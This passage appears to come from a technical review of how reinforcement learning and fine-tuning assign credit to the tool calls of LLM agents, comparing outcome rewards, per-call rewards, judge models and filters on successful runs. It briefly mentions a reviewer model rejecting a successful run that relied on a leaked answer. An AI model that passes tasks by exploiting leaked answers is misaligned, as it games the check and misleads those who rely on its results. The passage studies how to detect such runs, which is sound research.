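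Training often makes this worse by giving every token the same weight, so long runs count for more. The same length effect distorts pooled path credit. In the experiments, this weighting turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches. Retries also make the problem worse. Models tend to retry after a failed call, and retries are more common in runs that end in a wrong answer, so even a successful retry often gets penalised. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B this way on mathematics with a code tool, its accuracy rose at first and then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The share of its calls that ran successfully also shrank.

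The remedy raises the credit for a group's tool calls whenever their average credit is negative, compares runs with and without tools on the same question, and stores calls from correct runs as examples to imitate. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 28.63% to 33.24% for a 1.5B model and from 39.90% to 43.51% for a 3B model.

This improvement required no labels on individual calls. Storing calls from right runs is path credit applied to successes, and removing that part lowered the 1.5B model's performance by 3.03 points, slightly more than removing either of the other two parts. The main harm therefore seems to come from penalising calls in failed runs and from how the algorithm adds up the credit. That fits the human step labels on agent runs, where missed credits far outnumbered false ones.

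*SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that call tools and then reply to a customer. In one example, a customer asks whether an opened item can be refunded to the original payment method. The agent looks up the right order and policy, which allows only store credit, and then replies "Yes". A single reward for the whole run can penalise the two good calls for the bad reply. In another example, the agent looks up an order's history instead of its status and still replies correctly. Zhan and colleagues treat this as a bad call that gets rewarded, but the history included the delivery status and the expected time, so a judge reading the call in context might well accept it.

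One method trains an agent's tool calls only on a reward for the calls, and its reply only on a reward for the reply. A 7B model trained this way beat one trained on the sum of the two rewards by 2.53 points on held-out tasks similar to its training data, 1.36 on BFCL and 9.15 on τ²-Bench. This suggests that summing the rewards hurts performance even when good labels for the calls exist. It doesn't show how much performance is lost by training on outcomes alone, because both models had rewards for their calls.

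### Why outcomes reveal less about agents than about mathematics

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much a model can learn about steps from outcomes. They trained judge models to reason about a finished run, label each step and predict whether the result was right, but rewarded them only for that prediction.

This worked very well in mathematics, where one 4B model's F1 score for finding the first error in a solution rose from 60.3 to 85.2. On AgentProcessBench, the human-labelled agent runs described earlier, the same base model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the researchers also found that the ratio of improvement in judging steps to improvement in judging results was smaller for agents.

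They explain the difference with an inequality. Let $Y$ be the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome, $Z$ the judge's written reasoning, $R$ what the judge can tell before it reasons, and $P_e$ its error rate on outcomes. Then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H(D\mid Y,R)-H_b(P_e),$$

where $I$ measures shared information, $H$ measures uncertainty and $H_b$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. The first two terms on the right together equal the information that the step labels and the outcome share. In mathematics this is large, because a solution whose steps are all valid nearly always ends correctly. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, without any step being clearly wrong.

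When the shared information is small, the inequality guarantees little, though a judge might still learn more than the guaranteed minimum. Path credit's labels, by contrast, can't contain more information about the steps than the outcome does.

### Filtering successful runs

Developers also use successful runs for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy examples. Sahoo and colleagues note that common training datasets for software agents keep runs just because they passed. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out that the model then learns to imitate every step in those runs, including the poor ones. This training encourages useless calls in successful runs, without the failed runs that help cancel that effect in reinforcement learning.

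Some developers therefore filter more finely. For the search agent *Iris* (2026), a judge model finds poor turns in correct runs, such as redundant searches, and training skips those turns. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a model reviews each run without seeing its final reward. It can reject a successful run that relied on a leaked answer and keep a failed run that shows good diagnosis and recovery.

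Evidence that such filters produce better agents is still limited. Wu, Zhu and colleagues collected about 20,000 runs and trained models of three sizes on those with the best process scores. The share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts was 10 to 19 points higher than after training on randomly chosen runs. But their filter also required a correct result, so keeping only successful runs might have produced some of the gain. A fairer test would compare the same model fine-tuned on high-quality passing runs and on an equal number of randomly chosen passing runs. Sahoo and colleagues propose this as future work.

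*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares the two filters for agents whose task is to train other models. An agent fine-tuned on runs chosen for their behaviour scored 30.66 overall, against 26.13 when the runs were chosen for their outcomes. However, the outcome filter led to improvements in 8 of the 12 test settings, and the behaviour filter in 7. The outcome-filtered agent had no successful training runs in two settings, while the behaviour-filtered agent had at least one in all 12. If those two settings counted as zero, the outcome-filtered agent averaged about 31 on the other ten, so its lower overall score may come mostly from unreliability.
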